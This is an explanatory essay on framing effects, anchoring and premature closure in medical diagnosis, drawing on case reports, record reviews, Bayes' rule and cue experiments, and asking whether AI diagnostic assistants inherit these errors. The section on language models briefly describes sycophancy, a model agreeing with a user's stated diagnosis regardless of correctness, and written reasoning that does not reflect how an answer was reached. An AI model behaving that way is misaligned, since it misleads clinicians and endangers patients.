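# Framing effects and premature closure in medical diagnosis, and whether AI diagnostic assistants inherit or correct them

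## What framing and premature closure mean in diagnosis

Premature closure is a common diagnostic error in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives. Often something has already pointed the doctor toward that diagnosis, such as a referral letter, a colleague's remark or the habits of the doctor's own specialty. Researchers have studied how doctors reason since the 1970s, and the literature on these errors is large, with rather confusing terminology. Doctors and patients now also describe cases to language models and ask what the illness might be. These AI systems learn to predict and produce text from large amounts of existing text, so they could have picked up doctors' habits from their writing. They could also suggest diseases that a hurried doctor would not think of.

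Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015), in *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'*, describe a woman who came to an emergency department after two months of worsening breathlessness, with a cough and some weight loss. Her son gave the history without an interpreter and did not know all her medicines. A trainee radiologist thought the chest X-ray showed congested blood vessels, and a blood marker of heart strain was high. The emergency doctor handed her over to the night team as a patient with heart failure. She improved little over days of treatment. Two junior doctors suggested a lung disease instead, but the senior doctor dismissed the idea. On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived and showed that she had been taking infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan was normal, and a CT scan showed innumerable tiny nodules in her lungs. She had tuberculosis and a large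 pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking the arteries of the lungs, and she died about two weeks later.

### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describes diagnosis as a loop. The doctor gathers information by talking to the patient, examining them, ordering tests and consulting colleagues, then interprets it and forms a working diagnosis. This may be a single disease or a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. New findings change the ranking and shorten the list. Once only one or two candidates remain, the doctor should check whether the leading one explains all the symptoms and signs and fits the patient's risks, and whether the patient might have more than one disease.

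Doctors form a few hypotheses soon after meeting a patient and use them to decide what to look for next, according to Elstein and Schwarz (2002) in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, a review of thirty years of psychological research. This is efficient, since nobody can ask every question or order every test, but doctors don't ask about diseases they haven't thought of. Elstein and Schwarz note that in many complex problems the right answer is missing from the initial set, and that a doctor can quickly commit to one hypothesis and find it hard to rethink the case. Mull and colleagues cite research on emergency patients with vague symptoms in which the doctor's first three hypotheses included the true diagnosis only 29% to 83% of the time.

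At some point a doctor has to stop investigating, and no test shows when. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (2023) places that point where the clinician feels they have enough information to identify the disease. Doctors normally stop short of certainty, and they are right to. The National Academies describe the aim as reducing uncertainty enough to make good decisions about care, because further tests carry risks and a doctor can begin treatment on a probable diagnosis. The threshold for testing is low for conditions that kill quickly, such as pulmonary embolism. Stopping early is therefore an error only if a serious alternative was still open, which is much easier to see afterwards.

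### Two things that share the name "framing"

A framing effect occurs when presenting the same facts differently changes someone's judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous with *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), which showed that people reversed their preferences about money and human lives when the wording of a problem changed. The usual medical example is an operation that 90% of patients survive, which sounds better than one that kills 10%. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020) tested several such wordings on 79 medical students and 93 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Argentina. Almost every type of wording changed the answers of one group or the other.

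Gain-or-loss wording of this kind affects choices, such as whether to operate or to screen for cancer. Diagnostic framing is different because a label, referral note or opening detail influences which diagnoses the doctor considers. The literature tends to group the two together. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, illustrate the framing effect first with a patient handover and then with the survival and mortality figures, as if both were the same kind of framing.

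Some framing only rewords a fact, while other framing adds information. Ninety per cent survival and ten per cent mortality are the same fact, so a person who chooses differently depending on the wording is being inconsistent. Writing "heart failure" in a handover note instead of "breathless with a cough" adds a colleague's opinion, which a sensible doctor gives some weight. The error is giving it too much weight, which is harder to prove than inconsistency. Experimenters keep the patient's findings identical and change only the label, but it may still be reasonable for doctors to lean somewhat towards the labelled diagnosis. Even a good study of survival and mortality wording is therefore weak evidence about how labels affect diagnosis.

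Organ-specific framing is diagnostic framing that confines the search to one organ system or medical specialty. Suppose a family doctor sends a breathless patient to a heart clinic. The doctors there can easily start asking which heart disease the patient has, and stop considering tuberculosis without having ruled it out. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry, whose definitions are widely used in this field, has no entry under that name in *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* (2003). His closest entry is "triage cueing", in which the department a patient is sent to shapes what happens next, as in the maxim "Geography is destiny". The problem is worse because, as the National Academies point out, an illness that affects several organs may at first produce symptoms in only one.

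### Anchoring, momentum and closure

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first impression and adjusting too little to later findings. In the case of the woman with tuberculosis, Mull and colleagues see it in the night doctor's problem list, which included heart failure but no differential. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. The team dwelt on the X-ray and the blood marker, which fitted heart failure, and passed over the weight loss, which did not. Diagnostic momentum occurs when a tentative diagnosis comes to be treated as established as it passes between clinicians, particularly when each copies the previous note.

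Radiologists have their own terms for similar failures. "Satisfaction of search" is finding one abnormality and failing to look for another, and "satisfaction of report" is relying uncritically on the previous radiologist's reading. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre, in which satisfaction of search accounted for 22% of errors and satisfaction of report for 6%.

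Such cases end in premature closure, but writers disagree about how to classify it. Croskerry lists it as a powerful bias that accounts for many missed diagnoses. Mull and colleagues say it can result from framing, anchoring or any of the other biases. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, deny that it is a bias. They gave students vignettes (short written patient cases), some containing a salient distracting feature (a striking detail that suggests a wrong diagnosis), and concluded that closure results from confidence in an early, mistaken hypothesis. They blame the misleading information. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a reply to that experiment, agrees on this point and treats premature closure as a convenient label for the process of arriving at a wrong diagnosis.

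There is a little evidence on the order in which these biases appear. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (2021) reviewed 30 emergency cases and ranked the biases in each by when they appeared. Anchoring and framing had average positions of 1.69 and 1.87, compared with 3.89 for premature closure and 4.30 for diagnostic momentum. This fits only loosely with the view that premature closure is downstream of framing, because the order was reconstructed after the event. Premature closure also means ending the diagnostic search, so it will tend to come late in any sequence.

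Premature closure still seems better understood as a result than as a bias in its own right. The term describes what a doctor did but not why, and the reason might be a misleading label, a gap in knowledge or pressure to see other waiting patients. Teaching doctors to notice closure makes sense if it is such a bias, but if it follows from bad information or missing knowledge, those are the things to fix.

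The definitions also emphasize different errors. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a UCSF teaching primer, describes premature closure as treating a working diagnosis as final and not pursuing further tests. Other definitions emphasize the failure to consider alternatives. A doctor can make either error without the other, by ordering plenty of tests for the wrong short list of diagnoses or by writing a good list and then not investigating it.

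### What Bayes' rule adds

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a finding should change an opinion. For a disease D and a finding F:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) ÷ P(F)

P(D) is the prior, the probability of the disease before the finding. P(F | D) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that finding in a patient who has the disease. P(F) is the overall probability of the finding, calculated by multiplying prior by likelihood for every disease on the list and adding the results. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the disease after the finding.

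In a fictitious example, a breathless patient has exactly one of three conditions. Before any test, the doctor puts heart failure at 60%, lung disease at 30% and pulmonary embolism at 10%. The doctor then learns of a finding that occurs in 10% of patients with heart failure, 20% of those with lung disease and 60% of those with embolism. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06 in all three cases (0.6 × 0.1, 0.3 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.6), so the three diseases are now equally probable. If the patient had arrived with a "heart failure" label that moved the priors to 85%, 10% and 5%, the same finding would leave heart failure the most probable, at about 63%.

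| | Heart failure | Lung disease | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, no label | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood of the finding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Posterior, no label | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Prior, "heart failure" label | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Posterior, "heart failure" label | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Posterior, no label, embolism never on the list | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With the label, the probability of embolism reaches only 22%, and a busy doctor might stop investigating. But a second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 59%, and a third to 87%. Without the label, the corresponding figures are 67% and 88%, so after three findings the label hardly matters.

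The bottom row of the table differs because the disease was never on the doctor's list, which in effect gives it a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so further findings only redistribute belief among the diseases already listed, and the doctor may end up quite confident in one of them. More evidence can therefore correct anchoring, but it can't correct this form of closure until something puts the missing disease on the list, as the infliximab record and the scans did for the woman with tuberculosis. In the other form of closure, the doctor stops testing and never gets the second and third findings.

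Real anchoring is somewhat worse than the table suggests. Elstein and Schwarz report that people revise their opinions less than Bayes' rule requires, so a doctor who starts with a 5% probability of embolism would probably end below 22%. The order of information should not matter under the rule either, but in the research they review, information that came late in a case counted for more, so order does not always favour first impressions. They also doubt that more than a minority of clinicians reason by Bayes' rule in daily practice, so the rule is more useful for judging diagnoses than for describing how clinicians make them.

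Norman objects that a distracting detail is still clinical information, and that a purely Bayesian system would also shift towards the wrong disease on seeing it. A colleague's diagnostic label is evidence too. Raising the probability of heart failure from 60% to 85% because of the label is correct if colleagues apply it almost four times as often to patients who have heart failure as to patients who do not. The increase is too large if the label is less reliable than that, or if the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Something like double counting seems to have happened in Mull and colleagues' case, where the X-ray and the blood marker first prompted the label and then appeared in the notes as confirmation of it. A shift towards a misleading cue therefore shows bias only if it is larger than the cue justified.

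### Fast and slow thinking

Most writing on diagnostic error explains these mistakes through dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (system 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (system 2). A doctor who sees a bull's-eye rash and thinks of Lyme disease is using system 1. According to the National Academies, a sufficiently distinctive match can produce a diagnosis without system 2, while an unfamiliar or ambiguous picture leads the doctor to deliberately build and test a differential. Experts rely more on system 1 because they have more patterns to match. Much debiasing, meaning any training, prompt or procedure meant to reduce a cognitive bias, blames biases on system 1 and prescribes more of system 2. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman and colleagues (2024) reject this view and argue that errors arise in both kinds of thinking, caused by a failure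 to access the right knowledge. The National Academies concede part of this, since slow thinking cannot supply a fact that the doctor never learned. In the Bayes example, careful calculation cannot lead the doctor to embolism if it is missing from the table.

### How language models come to answer medical questions

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. A program has the model predict the next word or word fragment in passages from an enormous collection of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable. The text typically includes medical articles, case reports and patients' forum posts. After many repetitions, the model has stored a great deal of medical knowledge as associations between stretches of text and what tends to follow them. Developers don't program in Bayes' rule or a table of disease frequencies. If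 documents that mention heart failure early on tend to end with heart failure, an early mention will make the model more likely to predict that ending, sometimes correctly. Doctors also like to publish unusual cases, so disease frequencies in the text may not match those in a clinic.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, such as exam questions with answers or the records of one hospital department. It can add knowledge, but it may also tilt the model towards the diseases that department treats. Developers usually also train models on human preferences. People compare alternative answers to the same question, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This makes models much more useful, but people often prefer to hear that they are right. That preference is one likely source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree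 with what the user believes, whether or not it is correct. Asking a model to confirm a diagnosis makes this kind of agreement more likely, because the request tells the model what the doctor believes.

The prompt is the text that the model responds to, including the case, the question and any instructions. A role prompt is an instruction to act as a given person, such as a neurologist. Unless other software connects the model to images, records or search tools, the prompt contains all the information it has about the patient. Whoever wrote the prompt has therefore already done part of the diagnosis by choosing what to include and what to put first. The prompt can also include an earlier diagnosis, such as "heart failure" copied from a handover note.

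Since late 2024, the leading developers have also trained models to write out their reasoning, often at length, before giving an answer. Much of this training rewards attempts that reach the correct answer on problems where a program can check it. Each piece of text a model generates depends on all the text before it, so written reasoning can help a model as a written differential helps a doctor, by keeping the alternatives on the page. The model could also settle on a disease in the opening lines and spend the rest defending it. This process only loosely resembles system 2 thinking, and the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer.

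Models are easier to study than doctors in one respect. Al Essa and colleagues could show each student only one version of a given case, because a student who saw it twice would probably learn from the first encounter. An experimenter can give a model the same case a hundred times in separate conversations, with and without a particular sentence, and count how often the diagnosis changes. Repetition is necessary because a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

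A person usually reads the model's answer and can also err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. For example, a doctor who had already thought of embolism might dismiss it because the model didn't mention it.

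## Reviews of diagnostic errors and studies of medical records

Researchers can study premature closure and misleading labels by working backwards through the records of misdiagnosed patients. Most of the figures quoted about diagnostic error come from these reviews. They are fairly good evidence of which diseases doctors miss, but much weaker evidence of why doctors miss them.

### How common and harmful the errors are

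*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and Schaffer, 2023) estimated that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. The researchers multiplied the number of new cases of dangerous diseases by published rates of misdiagnosis and serious harm for each disease, then scaled the result up to all diseases. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) raised the figure to about 909,000 using more recent numbers of medical visits. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million, according to *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error* (Johns Hopkins Medicine).

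The number of errors is less certain than the number of deaths, because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. Newman-Toker gives the example of late cancer diagnosis. If researchers count even delays of under a month, they can find errors in more than half of patients, but fewer than 1% of those errors may cause serious harm. If they count only delays of more than six months, the error rate can drop below 10%, but a quarter to a half or more of those errors cause serious harm.

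Hospital studies differ for similar reasons. Dalal and colleagues, as described by Newman-Toker, reviewed 675 admissions to the general medical service of a large Boston hospital and estimated that 7.2% of such patients suffer a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% suffer severe harm. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found an error in 15% of the 347 patients they reviewed at five Swiss hospitals. Of the patients with an error, 83% were harmed, most often through a longer stay, short-term illness or extra treatment. Marx and colleagues think their rate is higher partly because they also counted missed opportunities in patients who never received a final diagnosis.

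Reviewers of medical records also miss errors, since they can't see that a doctor overlooked a symptom if nobody wrote it down. Newman-Toker cites two studies of the same two hospitals' emergency departments. The researchers who followed patients forward, with telephone calls, found harmful diagnostic events at 18 times the rate found by those who reviewed selected charts afterwards.

All these totals include errors of every kind, such as lost test results and misread scans, so 795,000 is not the toll of cognitive bias alone. No comparable national figure exists for premature closure or framing.

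### What reviewers find when they look for causes

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors involving internists, physicians who treat non-surgical illness in adults. The researchers found the cases through voluntary reports, hospital quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They then read the records and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

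In seven cases the researchers found only factors that were nobody's fault. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases, and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65. About 46 cases therefore involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

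This is weaker evidence than it first appears against Norman's view that errors come mainly from a failure to access the right knowledge, because a chart can show that the doctor never listed a disease without showing why. The doctor may not have known that the disease was possible, or may have known and not thought of it. Interviewing the doctor helps somewhat, but by then the doctor knows how the case ended.

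A bigger problem is that Graber and colleagues studied only errors. Doctors stop considering alternatives in nearly every case and are usually right, but a sample of errors cannot show how often. The cases were also not a random sample, so the ranking of causes may not hold in ordinary practice.

In *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) asked doctors to describe errors they had made or seen. They surveyed some by post and others at hospital lectures, where participants had 10 to 12 minutes to recall up to three cases. After exclusions, the study included 583 errors reported by 283 doctors. The reporting doctor had been directly involved in only 30% of them. Pulmonary embolism and drug reactions were the most often missed diagnoses, with 26 cases each.

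The researchers sorted the errors by the step at which diagnosis had mainly failed. Testing accounted for 44% and the clinician's assessment for 32%. The most common specific failure was not considering the diagnosis, or considering it late. This accounted for 19% of all errors, 24% of those that caused death, permanent disability or a near-fatal event, and 46% of those involving pulmonary embolism. For missed cancers, the leading causes were unordered tests and misread results. In one report, a patient with a history of pneumonia became acutely breathless after two or three days of immobility. The doctors diagnosed pneumonia again, but the cause was an embolism.

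Marx and colleagues used the same classification and found a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis in 40 (77%) of their 52 patients with errors. In half of the 52, doctors had given too much weight to a competing or coexisting disease. Most of the difference between this 77% and the 19% in Schiff and colleagues' study comes from how the two studies counted causes, rather than from Swiss doctors performing worse. Schiff and colleagues assigned each error one primary cause, while Marx and colleagues recorded every cause they could find, an average of 6.7 per error.

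Premature closure is hard to study with either method because testing errors are hard to separate from assessment errors, as Schiff and colleagues admit. A doctor who hasn't thought of a disease won't order the test for it, so some of the 44% of errors classed as testing errors may belong with the 32% classed as assessment errors.

Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2022), in the later paper *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, analysed 836 errors from malpractice claims, incident reports, hospital case conferences and discussions with specialists. One of the 21 recurring patterns they describe is assuming that a chronic disease explains a new symptom. For example, doctors attributed a patient's cough and weight loss to existing chronic lung disease and diagnosed lung cancer late. The label in such cases is correct, which makes the chronic disease a plausible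 explanation for almost any new symptom in the same organ.

### How one label passed between clinicians

Doctors treated a woman with tuberculosis for heart failure, and that diagnosis persisted through several changes of staff. The emergency doctor gave her a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, before handing her over. Mull and colleagues note that early treatment can itself influence later clinicians because it implies that someone has already made the diagnosis.

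The night doctor had six other admissions and nobody to question, because the emergency doctor's shift had ended and the patient's son had gone home. The night doctor passed the diagnosis to the day team, with a warning that the language barrier had limited the history. The day team ordered a heart scan that could have contradicted the diagnosis, but no cardiologist read it until the fourth day.

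The two junior doctors raised the possibility of lung disease on the third day, after reading the senior radiologist's report on the chest X-ray. Nobody had flagged the report, which supported the first reading but also mentioned faint, scattered opacities. The senior doctor replied that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, one made from the patient's symptoms and examination, and the junior doctors didn't raise the matter again. That night another team, called because the patient's oxygen level was falling, added a steroid, an antibiotic and a drug to open the airways. These are not treatments for heart failure, but the working diagnosis did not change until the next day.

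System failures and errors of judgement are hard to separate in this case. An interpreter might have obtained the full medication list on the first evening, and a prompt reading of the heart scan would probably have settled the diagnosis within a day or two. Participants in a later hospital conference on the case discussed the interpreter, the medication list and the scan, but avoided the diagnostic reasoning. Mull and colleagues discuss that reasoning and attribute seven named biases to it, in addition to premature closure.

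They also knew that she had died of tuberculosis. If she had turned out to have heart failure, the senior doctor's refusal to follow two juniors who had finished their first year of training two weeks earlier would have looked like the judgment of an experienced doctor. Readers would probably have found fewer than seven biases in the case.

### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable, and the decisions before it as worse, once one knows what happened. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured its effect on people looking for biases. They asked 37 physicians to read eight ambiguous case workups and mark which biases from a list were present. Half of the cases had endings that implied the diagnosis was correct, and the other half had endings that implied it was wrong. According to a US government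 summary of the study, the physicians were generalist members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine.

Reviewers found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied a diagnostic error, compared with 1.75 when it implied a correct diagnosis. They found individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied an error.

Part of that increase might be defensible, because a wrong diagnosis is some evidence of poor reasoning, much as a colleague's diagnostic label is some evidence of disease. But these physicians could judge the workup directly, so knowing the outcome seems to justify far less than a doubling.

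Their disagreement is harder to excuse. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For individual biases, Zwaan and colleagues found kappa values between 0.000 and 0.044, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An expert was hardly more likely to see anchoring in a case that another expert had flagged for it than in one that the other had not.

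Reviewers agree better on simpler questions. Two researchers in the 2009 survey by Schiff and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.58 (a measure of agreement beyond chance) on where the diagnostic process had failed. Dalal's reviewers reached 0.52 on whether there had been an error. The two reviewers in the study by Marx and colleagues reached 0.43, although they gave the same answer for 86% of patients. Most patients had no error, so the reviewers would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance. Both reviewers independently identified an error in the same 18 patients, and the team added another 32 only after discussing its disagreements.

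Reviews provide fairly solid evidence that doctors often failed to consider the correct disease, because a reviewer can check whether the disease appears in the notes. Judgements about whether they should have considered it are more prone to hindsight bias. Marx and colleagues tried to limit this bias by reading each chart in chronological order, though they still list it as a weakness. Claims that a particular bias caused the error are the least reliable. Graber's ranking of premature closure as the most common cause depends partly on such claims, as does the ranking of biases in the review of 30 emergency cases described earlier.

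The biases may still be real, but their definitions overlap, so one reviewer can reasonably say "anchoring" where another says "confirmation bias" about the same lapse. More reviews of the same kind therefore won't settle how much harm the biases do.

### Comparing patients with and without the label

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied the effect of a label without asking anyone to judge a doctor's reasoning. It used US Veterans Affairs records of 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients who already had a diagnosis of heart failure and arrived short of breath. Their breathlessness may be the heart failure getting worse, but it can also be caused by a pulmonary embolism. The study excluded patients already taking anti-clotting drugs, who were less likely to have an embolism.

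Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records a brief reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, this note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (short of breath, congestive heart failure). All the patients had heart failure, whether or not the note mentioned it, so the mention mostly made a known fact more prominent. This makes the comparison unusually clean for a records study.

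The researchers then compared what happened, adjusting for the patients' age, other illnesses and several risk factors for embolism. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so that a cautious doctor's habits would not distort the result.

| Adjusted result | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
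| Blood marker of heart strain measured | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors were about a third less likely to test for embolism when the note mentioned heart failure, and slower when they did test. They were also more likely to order the blood test for heart strain. This pattern suggests that the note may have led them to focus on the heart.

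The bottom row matters most. If nurses mentioned heart failure mainly in patients at lower risk of embolism, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have one. Ly and colleagues found no such difference and concluded that the mention had delayed the diagnosis without reflecting a lower risk. They compared testing decisions with later diagnoses, so no reviewer had to judge in hindsight what the doctor should have thought.

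The evidence for delayed diagnosis is weaker than the sample size suggests, because it rests on a difference of about eight patients. Before adjustment, Ly and colleagues counted 2 emboli diagnosed in the emergency department among 4,219 visits with the mention and 231 among 97,699 without it. At the second group's rate, the first would have had about 10. The difference in testing, by contrast, corresponds to roughly 200 patients. By 30 days, there were 43 emboli in the first group and 1,081 in the second, so emergency doctors had caught about 5% of the first group's total and 21% of the second's.

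The equal rates at 30 days also don't rule out a difference in risk. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, on a base of about 1.1%, so the labelled patients' risk could have been as much as a fifth lower or a third higher. Ly and colleagues assume that an embolism found within 30 days was already there at the visit. Some clots may have formed later, perhaps during a hospital stay, and these could conceal a real difference in the original risk. Doctors who test less will also miss some emboli altogether, which would make the labelled group's risk look lower than it was.

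The patients for whom nurses mentioned heart failure also differed from the others. They were more likely to have been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year (44% against 26%), and less likely to have chronic lung disease (52% against 69%), a fast heart rate (14% against 21%) or low oxygen (7% against 13%). By these measures, they looked more like people whose heart failure had worsened and less like people with a clot. The researchers adjusted for these differences, and a smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar but less precise results. They could not adjust for information missing from the records, such as whether a patient had swollen legs or was coughing up blood, or whether a nurse remembered the same patient arriving with the same problem a month before.

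The framing may also have come from the patient. Someone who tells the nurse that their heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the doctor too, and the doctor might respond to that without reading the note. Ly and colleagues can't exclude this. It would still be diagnostic framing, but rewriting triage notes would not prevent it.

JournalFeed's *Anchoring does triage information bias our workup*, a summary for emergency doctors, adds that the tests counted are not specific to embolism. A doctor might order a chest CT with contrast to look for something else. Some of the gap in testing could therefore reflect less suspicion of other lung diseases. That would weaken the claim about embolism in particular, though a doctor who stops looking for lung disease of any kind has narrowed the search in much the same way.

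"Diagnostic framing" may be a better name for the effect than "anchoring". In the original meaning of the term, according to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, an anchor can shift a judgement even when it is arbitrary, like a random number. A mention of heart failure, by contrast, is relevant to a breathless patient. The framing was probably organ-specific, since the doctors shifted towards tests of the heart.

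Even with these doubts, this is better evidence than a reviewer's judgment of a single chart. But it covers one symptom, one pair of diseases and a population that was 97.5% male. Ly and colleagues think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis of embolism, and they don't know whether the delay harmed anyone. They suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis at triage, while JournalFeed's reviewer would leave the information in and train doctors to respond to it better. To find out how much the words themselves matter, researchers have to assign them at random, which is much easier with written cases than with emergency department patients.

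## Experiments that give clinicians a misleading cue

The best-known experiment on how wording affects medical decisions concerns treatment, not diagnosis. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic illnesses to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others how many die.

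*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces the figures. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgical patients survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. All 100 radiation patients survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The mortality version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so 10 surgical patients die during or soon after the operation and no radiation patients die during treatment. Only 18% of people who read the survival version chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman think removing a 10% risk of immediate death seems a bigger gain to people than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%.

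The framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. According to *Puzzle surgery or radiation*, a web page that retells Kahneman's later account, 84% of the physicians chose surgery after the survival wording and 50% after the mortality wording.

In a later survey, *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) asked 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 recent hospital patients to interpret an imaginary drug trial. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one. Others read that 4% died instead of 6%, or that the new drug cut deaths by a third. A comparison group read all three descriptions. The wording biased doctors about as much as patients, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011).

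McNeil and colleagues also varied whether the treatments were named. More people chose surgery when the question identified it than when it appeared as an anonymous treatment with the same outcomes. This is closer to what a diagnostic label does, because the word "surgery" leads readers to draw on what they already believe about operations.

### How a suggested diagnosis changes the signs people see

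If a suggested diagnosis changes which findings a doctor reports in the first place, careful updating by Bayes' rule won't repair the damage.

Psychologists at McMaster University in Canada have studied the effect of such cues for decades. One of their papers, *Believing is seeing* (Leblanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002), examines how a diagnostic hypothesis affects the interpretation of clinical features. Leblanc's earlier thesis, *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (2000), describes a series of experiments on this question. Participants looked at photographs of patients or at electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Leblanc first biased them towards either the correct diagnosis or an alternative, then asked which clinical signs they could identify. The suggestion changed how often they reported the relevant signs and how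 they read ambiguous ones.

Leblanc then tried making the suggestion less credible, offering a rival diagnosis afterwards, and cutting the number of possible diagnoses. These changes greatly affected the diagnoses people gave but only slightly affected the signs they reported. People who heard a rival suggestion did not reinterpret what they had seen. So a colleague who proposes another disease may get the first doctor to consider it without changing how that doctor has described the patient. That description then goes into the notes, where the next reader, whether a colleague or a language model, cannot tell that a suggested diagnosis influenced it.

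Listing the alternatives doesn't seem to help much. In an ECG experiment by LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues, students learned ten diagnoses, then reported every feature they could see on new recordings that each came with a suggested diagnosis. Some students knew the answer was one of three named possibilities, while others knew only that it was one of the ten. The suggestion strongly influenced both groups, and the shorter list did not reduce its effect.

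Experts have shown similar effects. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists difficult films from normal patients and patients with bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. They paired the films with fictitious histories so that a history pointing to disease was as likely to accompany a normal film as an abnormal one. The histories changed both the features the radiologists reported and their diagnoses.

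A correct suggestion, however, helps people notice signs of illness. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, gave students and experts head-and-shoulder photographs, mostly from textbooks, that clearly showed a key sign of the illness. Both groups often missed it. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% when someone described the sign to them, and they reported more of these signs when they heard the correct diagnosis. The suggestion made them more sensitive to signs that were really there, not just more willing to report signs. Hiding every referral note from doctors would therefore prevent some correct diagnoses as well as some wrong ones.

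The effect can occur without haste or ambiguity. In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks (2006) used a laboratory version of the task in which participants rated how likely each new item was to belong to a suggested category before sorting it. Making this rating was enough to bias them substantially towards the suggestion, even though the items were clear, the rules were explicit and participants were not rushed.

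### How doctors bend new information

A doctor can also record every finding correctly but misjudge how much weight it deserves. The psychologist Olga Kostopoulou and her colleagues have measured this in family doctors. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney, 2009), 84 family doctors worked through a case with one ambiguous feature and others that supported either a heart problem or a musculoskeletal one. The heart problem could have killed the patient, so the doctors needed to consider it, but 47 of them (56%) gave only the musculoskeletal diagnosis.

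Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, examined how physicians become committed to a diagnosis. In the study, 102 physicians each read three scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses. Every scenario opened with information that favoured one diagnosis (the "steer") and continued with neutral cues. After each cue, the physicians rated which diagnosis it supported and updated their overall opinion. Another 36 physicians rated the same cues in random order, outside the scenarios, to provide a baseline.

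The physicians rated neutral cues as favouring the diagnosis they already leaned towards, and they distorted the cues more when their belief was stronger. The distortion averaged 1.78 points among doctors with up to ten years in practice and 1.04 among more experienced doctors.

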